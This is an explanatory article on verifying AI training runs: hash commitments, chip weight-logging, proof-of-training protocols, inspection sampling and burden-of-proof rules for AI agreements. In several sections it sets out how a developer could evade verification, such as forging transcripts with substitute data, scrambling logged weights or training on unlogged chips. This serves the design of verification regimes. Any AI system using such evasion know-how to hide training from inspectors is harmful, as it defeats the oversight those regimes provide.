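# Training declarations made during AI development, and who bears the burden of proof when records are missing

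## Why records made during training matter

A training declaration is a statement an AI developer makes during a model's training about the data and settings used and the state of the model at certain points. The idea interests people who work on AI rules and treaties because it is hard to tell from a finished model how it was trained. Suppose two states agree not to train models beyond a certain size, or on certain kinds of data. An inspector who receives only the finished model cannot tell whether the developer kept to the agreement. If the developer had to deposit records throughout training, the inspector could compare the model with them. A stricter version also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, so that when a model has no matching record, the inspector may presume a violation until the developer shows otherwise. No known agreement between states imposes such a rule on AI.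 So far there are technical proposals, some experiments, and experience from arms control and liability law that may or may not apply to AI.

### What training leaves behind

A neural network is at bottom a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training starts from random values. A program then takes a small batch of examples from the training data, measures how badly the network does on them (the loss), works out how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

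$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial w}$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $b$ for the number of examples in the batch, and $\eta$ for the step size. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. Developers save checkpoints during the run, which are copies of the weights from which they can resume after a crash. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observe in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that large runs already produce these routinely. The checkpoints, together with the code, the settings, the random seeds and the data in the order of use, make up a training transcript, from which another party could in principle repeat the run.

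A model's final weights alone are not enough to verify its training history. A developer (the prover) could give an inspector (the verifier) the finished weights and claim that they are the random starting point and that no training has happened yet. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for checking rules on large training runs, gives this as a trivial example of a spoof. Statistical tests of randomness can catch the crude version, because trained weights do not look random, but Choi and colleagues warn that an attacker can choose initial weights close to the intended final weights and still pass. A better remedy is Shavit's proposal to require every developer to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a known pseudorandom generator. The verifier can then run the generator again and compare the results.

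A fixed starting point does not establish which data came next. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied developers' promises to make a model forget somebody's data. They found that two datasets with no example in common can lead to the same weights, up to an arbitrarily small error, because each update uses the average gradient of a batch. If two examples have gradients 2 and 4 for some weight, their average is 3. Two different examples with gradients 1 and 5 have the same average and so produce the same update. A prover can therefore take an honest log and replace each batch containing a forbidden example with an innocent batch that has nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and carried it out on standard models and datasets. They conclude that an auditor can check the process but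 not the end product.

It is less clear how easily a forger could find substitute data. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyzes this for linear regression. There, the data points that could replace a given one and produce exactly the same update all lie on two curves in the space of possible points. A random search would almost never find them, but the curves have an explicit formula (each substitute input is a rescaled copy of the original), so a forger who is free to invent data doesn't need to search. Forgery is presumably much harder for someone who must choose from a fixed list of real documents, which is one reason to make developers commit to the list early.

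The same training procedure can also produce different weights. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that two honest runs from different random starts end in different but equally valid weights, so a verifier cannot simply follow the published recipe and compare results. Even with identical seeds, small hardware-level differences in the arithmetic keep two runs from producing exactly the same weights.

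Finished models do keep some trace of their training, though. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that language models memorise late training examples better than early ones. Anyone with the ordered list of training examples can compute how probable each one is under the model and correlate that with its position in the list. If the trainer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model will show no correlation beyond chance. The test was run on more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and gave p-values of about $10^{-8}$ or less in all but six cases, which is strong evidence of descent. But the test requires the ordered record, and although it can show that a given training run contributed to a model, it can't rule out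 other contributions.

### Hashes, commitments and hash trees

The useful record dates from the training itself, and the verifier needs some assurance that nobody rewrote it afterwards. Cryptographic hash functions provide this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible. A developer can commit to a checkpoint by publishing its fingerprint. If the developer hands over the checkpoint a year later, anyone can hash it and compare the fingerprints. Until then, outsiders learn practically nothing about the weights. If the content is short or guessable, such as a single setting, an outsider could hash every likely value and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer adds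 a long random number before hashing and reveals it when handing over the content.

A hash tree lets one fingerprint stand for many files. Take four checkpoints, A, B, C and D:

- The developer hashes each checkpoint and gets the fingerprints a, b, c and d.
- The developer joins a and b and hashes the pair to get ab, then does the same with c and d to get cd.
- Hashing ab and cd together gives the root. The developer publishes only that.

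Months later the verifier asks to see C. The developer hands over C and two fingerprints, d and ab. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C is the checkpoint behind the commitment. The developer does not have to reveal A, B or D. The number of extra fingerprints needed for an opening grows very slowly, from two for four checkpoints to ten for 1,024.

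A hash chain is simpler for a record that grows step by step. Each new fingerprint is a hash of the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so altering one entry changes every later fingerprint. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) builds its training ledger this way.

### The 2020 scheme

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, applied hash trees to a whole training run. He worked at Germany's federal office for information security and was concerned about poisoning, in which an attacker slips doctored examples into the training data to manipulate the model. He describes training as a chain of networks, $f_0 \to f_1 \to \dots \to f_k$, where each step depends only on the current network, the next batch and the settings. The developer signs the root of a hash tree whose leaves hold what someone else would need to repeat the chain: the architecture,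 the loss function and optimisation method, the random seeds, and a numbered list with the hash of every training example. For each checkpoint, the leaves also hold the step count, the weights, and the numbers of the examples used to reach the next checkpoint.

In a full check, the verifier confirms the signature, hashes the data and repeats the entire training, which takes as much computation as the original run. Berghoff therefore offers a partial check. The verifier picks some of the transitions between neighbouring checkpoints, the developer opens only the leaves for those transitions, and the verifier reruns only those parts of the training. The developer must not know beforehand which transitions will be checked, because a dishonest developer would then follow the declared training only in those parts.

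A verifier who checks only a sample of a training run can miss fraud. If the run has $m$ transitions, the verifier checks $v$ of them and the prover has falsified $a$, the probability of missing the fraud is roughly $e^{-av/m}$. In Berghoff's example, the verifier checks 50 of 2,500 transitions, the prover has falsified 5, and the fraud goes undetected about nine times in ten. In a worse case he describes, the prover misstates the number of steps in a single transition to hide a large amount of poisoned training there, and the record still looks ordinary. Only re-executing that transition is guaranteed to reveal the fraud.

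Berghoff treats training as deterministic, but hardware noise makes results vary, so later schemes such as SciCheck accept a re-executed stretch that ends close enough to the committed weights. For a rule about declarations, the timing of the commitment matters more. The root of Berghoff's tree covers every checkpoint, including the last, so the developer can compute it only after training ends. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking a provider that trains models to order, also has the provider post its checkpoint root after training. This stops the provider from changing checkpoints after learning which ones the verifier will examine, but it does not stop the provider from making up a training history by working backwards from the finished weights before posting the root.

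Commitments made during training prevent much of the faking that would be possible afterwards. Shavit argues that a developer who must commit to data and settings before training cannot choose fake ones that lead to the final model, because the developer does not yet know what that model will be. Nguyen and colleagues have the scientist post one root after every epoch (one pass through the data), though they tested only models of up to 500,000 parameters and did not implement the public ledger. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, sign a record of every update as it happens. For a model of about 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19 percent and used at most 11 percent more memory. Their practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machines, and a verifier facing a hostile state might not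 accept that assumption.

### What a dated commitment proves

A commitment with a trustworthy date proves that certain data existed by that date and have not changed since. The date has to come from a source the developer doesn't control, such as a public ledger or a receipt signed by the verifier, because developers can write any date into their own files.

A hash commitment does not prove that the data are true, since a developer can hash nonsense as easily as a real checkpoint. In the forgeries that Nguyen and colleagues built for their tests, the forger repeatedly committed the last genuine checkpoint for steps that never took place. Such a commitment opens correctly, and only re-execution exposes it. Berghoff stresses that, even in his own scheme, a true transcript does not prove that the training data were harmless. A flawless transcript of one run also does not show what the developer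 did on other machines. Shavit suggests that responsible companies publish hashed transcripts voluntarily, but concedes that this would not rule out undisclosed models.

Arms inspectors call a declaration correct if what the party declared is true, and complete if the party declared everything it should have. (Cryptographers use "completeness" differently, to mean that an honest prover passes the check.) Commitments and re-execution can help a great deal in verifying correctness, but on their own they help very little with completeness. For that, a verifier needs another source of evidence, such as an inventory of computing hardware or, in the nuclear case, the physical traces that nuclear archaeology uses to estimate past production. A presumption against undeclared models is an attempt to narrow this gap by legal means, but it applies only once somebody has found the model.

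### Three rules about missing records

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above a certain amount of computing power, and an inspector finds a developer using a model for which nobody posted a commitment. What follows depends on the rule, and three different rules are easy to confuse.

If developers have a duty to keep records, a missing record breaches that duty but does not by itself establish any other wrongdoing. The penalty for the breach, such as a fine, can be the same whether the unrecorded run was enormous or a student exercise. A presumption instead treats the missing record as establishing that the developer carried out a forbidden run, with all the consequences of that, unless the developer disproves it.

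An honest developer whose disk failed will care a great deal whether the rule leads to a fine for poor archiving or a finding that it broke a treaty. The rule also matters to a developer that is cheating. If the worst penalty for a missing record is a modest fixed fine, the cheat may lose less by destroying the record and paying than by disclosing it. This is the main argument for presuming a violation when records are missing. Shavit comes close to such a presumption when he writes that a refusal to comply with verification would itself be an indication of guilt, as in financial audits. But an indication is only one piece of evidence, whereas a presumption decides the question unless someone brings other evidence. Shavit's point also concerns deliberate refusal, and records can go missing by accident.

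A presumption based on missing records must also specify which records developers have to keep and for how long. Shavit estimates that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes. In SciCheck, the scientist deletes the checkpoints that the verifier did not randomly select, which cuts peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A rule that didn't allow for such deletions would make a developer who followed this protocol appear to have destroyed evidence.

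"Burden of proof" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the duty to produce evidence that a tribunal could reasonably believe, or the duty to persuade the tribunal, which means losing if the evidence is evenly balanced. If a presumption shifts only the duty to produce, a developer who brings partial logs and a repair bill for the disk may have done enough, and the accuser must then prove the forbidden run in the ordinary way. If it shifts the duty to persuade, the same developer loses if the tribunal remains undecided. Liu and Sharma write that they put the burden of proof "where it belongs, on the trainer", but they shift only the work of producing evidence: the trainer makes the record and a verifier checks it with little computation. Their system does not address who loses when the record is missing.

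### The scheme in five steps

Put together, a full scheme would run like this:

1. Declare. Before the run starts, the developer registers the settings, the random seed and the dataset, the last as a list of hashes in the order of use. Shavit notes a difficulty with online reinforcement learning, where the training data come into being during the run and no one can list them beforehand.
2. Commit. During the run the developer posts, at agreed intervals, the root of a hash tree over the newest checkpoints, in a place that fixes the date.
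3. Match. When a finished model turns up, the verifier looks for the transcript that leads to it. Each stretch has to begin with the weights that ended the one before, and the last has to end with the model in hand. Nguyen and colleagues admit that their protocol does not yet require this, so that a cheat could commit one run and submit the model from another.
4. Challenge. The verifier draws stretches at random and re-executes them. If a prover has wholly fabricated a share $s$ of the run, $k$ draws all miss it with a probability of at most $(1-s)^k$, so catching 95 percent of runs with a tenth fabricated takes 29 draws. *Verde* (2025) handles a different situation, in which two trainers have run the same job and disagree. A referee compares their hashed checkpoints to find where they first diverge, the trainers rerun that stretch with finer checkpoints, and so on down to a single step.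 With ten checkpoints per round they repeat about 11 percent of the training.
5. Rebut. If no record matches, or a challenge fails, the developer gets a chance to disprove the violation.

The technical work above helps least with rebuttal. An honest developer who has lost the transcript cannot recreate the model by training it again, because the new run will end in different weights. If the ordered list of training data has survived, the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues could link the model to that list, which would partly explain where the model came from. But a developer accused of a separate, hidden run has to prove that no such run took place. The outcome may then depend almost entirely on whether the developer must only produce some evidence or must persuade the decision-maker.

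## Shavit's 2023 proposal for logged chips and training transcripts

A developer accused of a hidden training run could defend itself much better if its chips had recorded what they computed. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, built his 2023 framework around such a record. He wanted governments to have high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of specialised AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules, while developers kept their models, data and settings secret. The framework requires chips to log traces of the networks they train, developers to keep a transcript of every run, and authorities to track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

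### From a chip's memory to a transcript

A large network does not fit on one chip, so developers split its weights into fragments and each chip holds one in memory. Shavit proposes firmware (the low-level software built into a chip) that occasionally copies the fragment in memory and logs a hash of it. The copying has to happen at random times, because a developer who could predict them could load a harmless network just before each copy and put the real one back afterwards.

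Suppose a chip makes such a copy on 12 March, and an inspector picks that chip in June and reads its log. The inspector can learn almost nothing from the hash alone, so the developer has to supply two more things. One is the fragment itself, which someone must have kept, so that the inspector can hash it and compare the result with the log entry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, mentions logging either a short hash on the chip or the full weights in outside storage, ideally with the chip's cryptographic signature.

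The verifier also needs the transcript of the training run that the fragment came from. The verifier takes the last checkpoint before the copy, reruns the training up to that moment, and compares the result with the fragment. Hardware noise means the two will match only approximately, so comparing their hashes won't work. The hash instead shows that the fragment is the one the chip held, while the rerun shows that the training described in the transcript leads to that fragment. If both checks succeed, the verifier can search the transcript for anything the agreement forbids, such as a banned dataset or too much computing power. Shavit proposes doing this on a cluster that both sides trust, so that the developer's secrets stay there.

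In a scheme that relies on hash trees alone, like Berghoff's, everything the verifier checks comes from the developer, who can leave out a forbidden run altogether. Shavit's firmware would save fragments of that run in the chip's log, and the developer doesn't choose which ones. The verifier doesn't need to find the forbidden model first, because even if the developer has hidden or deleted it, the fragments remain in the log and need an explanation.

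The proposal also benefits honest developers. If a developer's sampled chips all match its transcripts, it has good statistical evidence that no large hidden run happened on those chips.

Shavit's proposal assumes that the firmware works as intended for years on chips kept in the developer's own building. An operator who could replace the firmware could make it skip copies of the weights or log noise instead. Existing chips already have some protections to build on. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, checks its firmware's signature when it starts, and can attest to its state. But Ansari also finds that these features, which protect customers of commercial clouds, fall well short of what would withstand a state with physical access to the chip.

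A developer might leave the firmware alone and instead scramble the weights in memory, so that the logged fragment does not look like part of a network. The developer could then avoid explaining the fragment if the rule covers only fragments that look like weights. A rule that requires an explanation for everything in the log would prevent this, but it would also burden anyone who uses the chips for weather models.

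### What a transcript has to prove

Shavit calls the task of checking transcripts Proof-of-Training-Transcript, or PoTT. In a PoTT protocol, the developer presents a transcript and claims that it produced certain weights. The verifier should accept the true transcript and, with high probability, reject any false one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the developer's goal as proving that its transcript is the only feasible one that leads to the fragments observed in the chip logs.

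The word "only" matters because a protocol that merely checked whether a transcript leads to the logged fragment would accept a good forgery of the kind Thudi and colleagues carried out.

PoTT is a variant of Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. In both, the trainer saves checkpoints and a verifier replays parts of the run. Proof-of-Learning is mainly meant to catch people who claim a model they didn't train, so it is enough if faking a history takes about as much computation as training would have. But a developer hiding a forbidden run did train the model, has all the real checkpoints, and owns a great deal of computing power, much of which it may be willing to use on a forgery.

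Shavit proposes making developers commit to their data and settings before training. Suppose a developer wants to train on a forbidden list of documents and later claim that it used an innocent list. If it can write the transcript after the run, it already knows which weights the chips have logged. It can then search, one batch at a time, for innocent data that would have produced those weights, changing the order or the step size whenever the search gets stuck.

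Now suppose the developer has to register everything on 1 March. It registers G with a fixed order, seed and settings, but then trains on F, and on 12 March a chip logs a fragment. To pass the check, a run on G in the registered order would have to produce that fragment. There is no reason to expect this, because the developer did not know the fragment when it registered G and cannot change G afterwards.

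There is a way around this for a developer who has done the forbidden run once already. It would know where F leads, could design G to lead to the same place, and could then register G and carry out the "official" run. But the first run also took place on chips, and those chips logged fragments dated before the registration. The trick therefore requires chips without logs, or a first run small enough to escape the inspectors. Early commitment would be a good deal weaker without the chip logs. (The logs also need dates that the developer can't alter, or it could pass off the first run as part of the second.)

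A developer can also tell a smaller lie by registering a list that omits only a few thousand documents. Rerunning training on that list would produce weights close to the real ones, perhaps within the tolerance needed to allow for hardware noise. Experiments are needed to determine how small a lie the checks can detect, and Choi and colleagues took up that question later in 2023.

### How many chips to inspect

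Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of reading every chip's log. They discover a forbidden run if at least one chip in the sample took part in it and saved a copy of the model's weights during the run.

Say there are $N$ chips in total, each able to perform $r$ operations per second, and the forbidden run needs $H$ operations within a window of length $T$. The run then occupies a share $s$ of all chips:

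$s = \frac{H}{r\,T\,N}$

If a chip makes $\lambda$ copies per day on average, at random times, the probability that it makes at least one during the window is

$q = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$

A randomly drawn chip therefore exposes the run with probability $sq$. To find the run with probability $P$, the inspectors need $n$ draws:

$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-sq)}$

One of Shavit's cases is a run of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the $10^{25}$ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. There are 100,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second and making a copy every ten days on average. The window is 30 days, and the inspectors want a 90 percent chance of success.

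- The run needs 3,819 chips for the whole 30 days, which is 3.8 percent of the total.
- A chip in the run makes three copies on average, and about 95 percent of the chips make at least one.
- A randomly drawn chip exposes the run with a probability of about 3.6 percent.
- It takes 62.3 draws to reach 90 percent, or about 760 inspections a year.

Shavit's table gives 771. The difference is of no consequence, and his figure comes out if one replaces $\ln(1-sq)$ with the approximation $-sq$.

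So inspectors would examine fewer than one chip in a hundred each year. More frequent copies would help them very little. One copy a day would reduce the number of inspections only to about 720, because nearly all the chips in the run already have a copy at the lower rate. One copy every hundred days would raise the number to about 2,800.

A cheat might try to avoid detection by training on fewer chips for longer. With 382 chips for 300 days instead of 3,819 for 30, each inspection would be a tenth as likely to find one of them, but inspectors would have ten times as long to look. At the same inspection rate, the chance of discovery by the end of the run would still be about 90 percent, though the discovery might come months later.

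A developer is more likely to evade detection by training a smaller model. With the same inspections, a run a tenth the size over the same 30 days goes unnoticed about four times in five. The number of inspections needed also grows in proportion to the total number of chips, because the forbidden run uses a smaller share of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Finding the same run among that many chips would take about 156,000 inspections a year. That is still less than one percent of the chips, but it would require a large organisation with a large travel budget.

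Inspectors might travel less if chips were sent to them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses asking users at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, to confirm that exported chips are still where they should be. It classes this method as novel and relatively invasive. If chips kept logs, inspectors could read those at the same time.

### Refusals, lost transcripts and failed matches

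Shavit compares a refusal to comply with a refused financial audit, but this comparison supports a weaker rule than treating refusal as proof of a violation. If a company will not show an auditor its books, the auditor normally declines to give an opinion on the accounts. This can be disastrous for the company, because lenders and regulators will draw their own conclusions, but the auditor has not made a finding of theft.

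A refusal to allow inspection is weaker evidence of a violation when there are plausible innocent reasons to refuse. A state may turn inspectors away because it is hiding a forbidden training run, or because the same chips process material for its intelligence services. If an inspection would hand the developer's weights to a rival, honest and dishonest parties would both refuse, and a refusal would show very little. The confidentiality in Shavit's design therefore has a second purpose, which is to make refusal more suspicious by reducing what an honest party would lose by cooperating.

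Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention two ways an agreement could treat a refusal. It could presume that the refusing party committed a substantive violation, and they cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for this. It could also define refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second seems easier to defend because nobody has to guess what the party was hiding. But, as with a fixed fine for missing records, a cheat may prefer the procedural penalty if it is smaller than the one for the substantive violation.

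The case is different if the developer cooperates fully, but nobody can produce a transcript that matches a hash the inspector found in a chip's log. The developer hasn't refused anything, yet the inspector has some evidence, because the log shows that on a certain date the chip held data the developer can't account for. The inspector doesn't know whether the chip was one of 4,000 in a forbidden run or one of ten in a student's abandoned experiment.

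Further inspections can help settle this without a presumption. Suppose the inspector draws another 1,000 of the 100,000 chips and looks at their logs for the same month. If the unexplained chip belonged to the run in Shavit's example, about 36 of the new chips should also hold unexplained fragments. If it belonged to a ten-chip experiment, most likely none will. The developer can therefore offer evidence that the run was small even though it can never recover the transcript. This method can't show what data the developer used, so it is much more useful for enforcing a limit on computing power than a ban on certain data.

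Under the same sampling figures, a strict presumption would be hard on honest developers. If all the chips in the example are busy training, the year's 760 inspections turn up nearly 2,300 fragments, each of which needs a transcript. Suppose disk failures and clerical errors leave one fragment in a thousand without a transcript, and each loss is independent of the others. An entirely honest operator would then have at least one unexplained fragment in about nine years out of ten. In practice, losses would cluster because a lost transcript affects every fragment from its run, so bad years would be rarer but worse. Either way, if one unmatched fragment were enough to establish a violation, nearly every developer would eventually be found guilty of one. A more sensible rule would require a pattern of missing records, or several unexplained chips from the same period.

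In the remaining case, the developer supplies a transcript, but the rerun's result differs too much from the logged fragment. A forged transcript would cause this, but so would a damaged checkpoint, an unrecorded software update, or one wrong setting in the file. The developer may be able to find the error and try again, though a verifier would have to limit the number of attempts because a forger would learn something from each. In an appendix, Shavit says that a failed check prompts "an investigation". An investigation is not a finding of guilt, and he doesn't specify who loses if it is inconclusive.

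Shavit's framework therefore places a heavy duty on the developer to produce evidence, but does not automatically decide against the developer when evidence is missing. Such a rule could be added, and the case for it seems strongest when a developer refuses to produce evidence, since refusal is deliberate, and weakest when a single transcript is lost.

### Chips and runs that escape the logs

Shavit acknowledges that chips sold before the scheme begins would lack logging firmware, and that the authorities may not know who owns them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes logging on existing chips as worth trying, though it would be more secure on chips with strong protection. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure chips.

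This gap is large. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China in general, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, while the run in Shavit's example needs fewer than 4,000. They also report that satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, so this run could fit in a building that satellites may well miss. If so, the inspectors' 90 percent chance of success applies only to the chips on their list.

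Shavit exempts other chips because he did not want to restrict consumer devices, and a rule that put government firmware into every gaming computer would have little support. The exemption is safe as long as exempt chips are poor substitutes for data-centre chips in large training runs, which could change as methods for training over slow connections improve. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

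The framework is not meant to cover small training runs, which is a problem if the computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls over time. The authorities could lower the threshold, but a threshold ten times lower would require about ten times as many inspections.

Shavit had no PoTT protocol that he could prove secure, and he left developing a provably secure and efficient one to future work. This weakens any presumption built on a failed match, since a tribunal would want to know how often the test is wrong. Early commitment also only works if the developer knows its data in advance, which rules out online reinforcement learning.

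### What exists now

A chip that logs weights the way Shavit proposed in 2023 still seems to be some years off. Ansari grades proof-of-training, including Shavit's version, as "requires R&D", the survey's label for plausible techniques with no working prototype. The H100's confidential-computing features would be a natural starting point, but Ansari notes that current versions don't support work spread over several chips, and large training runs use hundreds or thousands.

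In 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that on-chip weight logging needed another one to five years of work and PoTT one to three, and rated the feasibility of both as medium. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious project, in which a secure processor attached to the AI chip would check a detailed record of its computations. The paper estimates about 20 person-years for a language to describe the work and a system to check it, and another four for tools to translate existing programs. That is little labor by the AI industry's standards, so engineering effort may not be the main obstacle. Getting the hardware into use takes longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread. If a manufacturer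 had started in 2026, inspectors could have relied on the logs from some time between 2031 and 2034.

Partly for this reason, some researchers have proposed keeping the independent record off the chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device that would hash all data entering and leaving a data centre. They have estimated the cost of a demonstration version but have not built one. As with Shavit's logs, the developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the hashes.

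A simpler kind of outside evidence has at least been tested in a laboratory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work only. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in several ways. The test covered only one chip and a small model, and the method depends on the operator not training secretly while the verifier makes the reference recordings. The sensor can also show only that a chip was training, so the verifier would still need a transcript to find out what it was training and on which data.

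## Experiments on telling a true training transcript from a false one

Researchers have made false training transcripts to test whether a verifier would notice. The verifier can rerun parts of the recorded training, or test whether each checkpoint shows traces of the data the developer claims to have just used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists both methods as ways to carry out Proof-of-Training-Transcript, the problem Shavit left open. Their accuracy matters for any rule that presumes a violation when a transcript fails a check, because each false alarm would force an honest developer to disprove a violation it didn't commit.

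### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) used reruns of training to settle disputes over stolen models. Its verifier loads a saved checkpoint, trains on the examples the trainer listed for the segment between that checkpoint and the next, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance is below a tolerance.

The tolerance must exceed the largest error that honest reruns produce, or honest trainers will fail. It must also be smaller than the distance between two models that different people trained independently, or a stranger's model could pass. The verifier can measure both values. Jia and colleagues suggested that the law might prescribe the acceptable range.

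To save computation, their verifier reruns only the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch. Honest updates tend to be small, and the researchers expected a faker's shortcuts to produce large ones. But later researchers produced false transcripts that passed the original checks.

### What Proof-of-Training-Data requires

In 2023 Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they called Proof-of-Training-Data. A developer has trained a model on a dataset $D^*$ and gives the verifier a transcript. A valid protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

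$\Pr[\text{verifier accepts the true transcript}] \ge 1 - \delta_1$

$\Pr[\text{verifier rejects a transcript with another dataset } D \ne D^*] \ge 1 - \delta_2$

Here $\delta_1$ limits the rate of false accusations and $\delta_2$ limits the rate of missed violations, and both must be much smaller than one half. The limit on missed violations has to hold against every computationally feasible cheating method, including methods that take more computing power than the training did.

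Choi and colleagues did not prove that their protocol meets this definition. They described it as a set of heuristics and an opening proposal. They conceded that any check that uses much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples.

To meet the definition, a protocol needs faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from the declared training. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would honestly have led to the same model. If a developer trained on dataset F but declares dataset G, the verifier can rerun the training and detect checkpoints that G does not produce, but not a forgery like those by Thudi and colleagues, in which G leads to nearly the same weights.

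For faithfulness, the decisive test is still to rerun a segment. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be neighbouring checkpoints and $\hat{W}_i$ the weights that the verifier gets by repeating the training between them. The reproduction error is

$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$

The error is the gap between the verifier's result and the recorded one, divided by the average distance the two runs covered. This division makes fast and slow phases of training comparable. If both runs moved 10 units and ended half a unit apart, the error is 0.05. If they moved 10 units in unrelated directions, they end about 14 units apart, and the error is about 1.4. A segment counts as reproducible if the error stays below a chosen limit $\epsilon$ in nearly all reruns.

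### A seed made from the data

To ensure uniqueness, Choi and colleagues did not let the developer choose the initial weights or data order. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, statistical tests of the initial weights detected ordinary training after only one to seven steps, but such tests do not stop a developer who picks those weights carefully.

The developer therefore hashes every example in the dataset, joins the hashes end to end, adds a random number $r$, and hashes the whole string:

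$s = H(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r)$

Public generators turn the seed $s$ into the initial weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order stay out of training and serve as validation data. The developer may choose $r$, so it can run several experiments on the same dataset.

Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the entire data order. A developer who trained on F and declares G would have to show that training on G produces the same model, with initial weights and a data order it could not choose. It could try many values of $r$ or many slightly altered versions of G, but Choi and colleagues expect that it could do no better than guess. This seems to give some of the protection of registering the dataset in advance, even when nobody can confirm the registration date.

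Their argument is informal, however, and they point out exceptions. A linear model ends up with nearly the same weights from any starting point, so fixing its initial weights achieves nothing. They also assume that nobody can invent examples that push the weights in a chosen direction regardless of what the weights are. They knew of no method for doing so in 2023.

### Traces of recent data

Rerunning every segment costs as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that needs no training at all. They found that a language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on comparable text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measured memorisation as

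$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on validation data} - \text{loss on } d$

The verifier then looks at the jump from one checkpoint to the next:

$\Delta_i(d) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$

The jump should be unusually large at checkpoint $i$ if the developer used $d$ in segment $i$, but there will normally be no jump if the developer made up the checkpoint.

The same measure helps check the data order. The verifier picks, say, 100 examples that the developer claims to have used in a given segment, and counts how many have a jump above the median for all training data. If the claimed order is false, each example has an even chance of being above the median, so the count should be about 50. A count of 65 or more would occur by chance about once in 570 tries.

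A developer might also skip part of the declared data, for instance because a safety rule required training on it. Choi and colleagues derived an upper limit on the share skipped. The verifier finds the value below which the lowest 10 percent of validation examples fall, measured by their jumps. It then calculates what share of the segment's examples fall below the same value and divides:

$\lambda = \frac{\text{share of the segment's examples below the value}}{\text{share of validation examples below the value}}$

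Suppose 1 percent of properly used examples fall below the value. In an honest segment, $\lambda$ is 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1. If the developer secretly skipped half the segment, the skipped examples should behave like validation data, since the model never trained on them. The share below the value then rises to 5.5 percent, and $\lambda$ to 0.55. In both cases the true share skipped is no greater than $\lambda$.

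A low value of $\lambda$ can therefore clear the developer of having skipped much data. A high value means only that the test could not rule out a large omission, and Choi and colleagues use it as a reason to rerun the segment. It is easy to misread a high value as an estimate of the missing data, and it would be a mistake to presume guilt from it alone.

### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had released the exact order of the training data.

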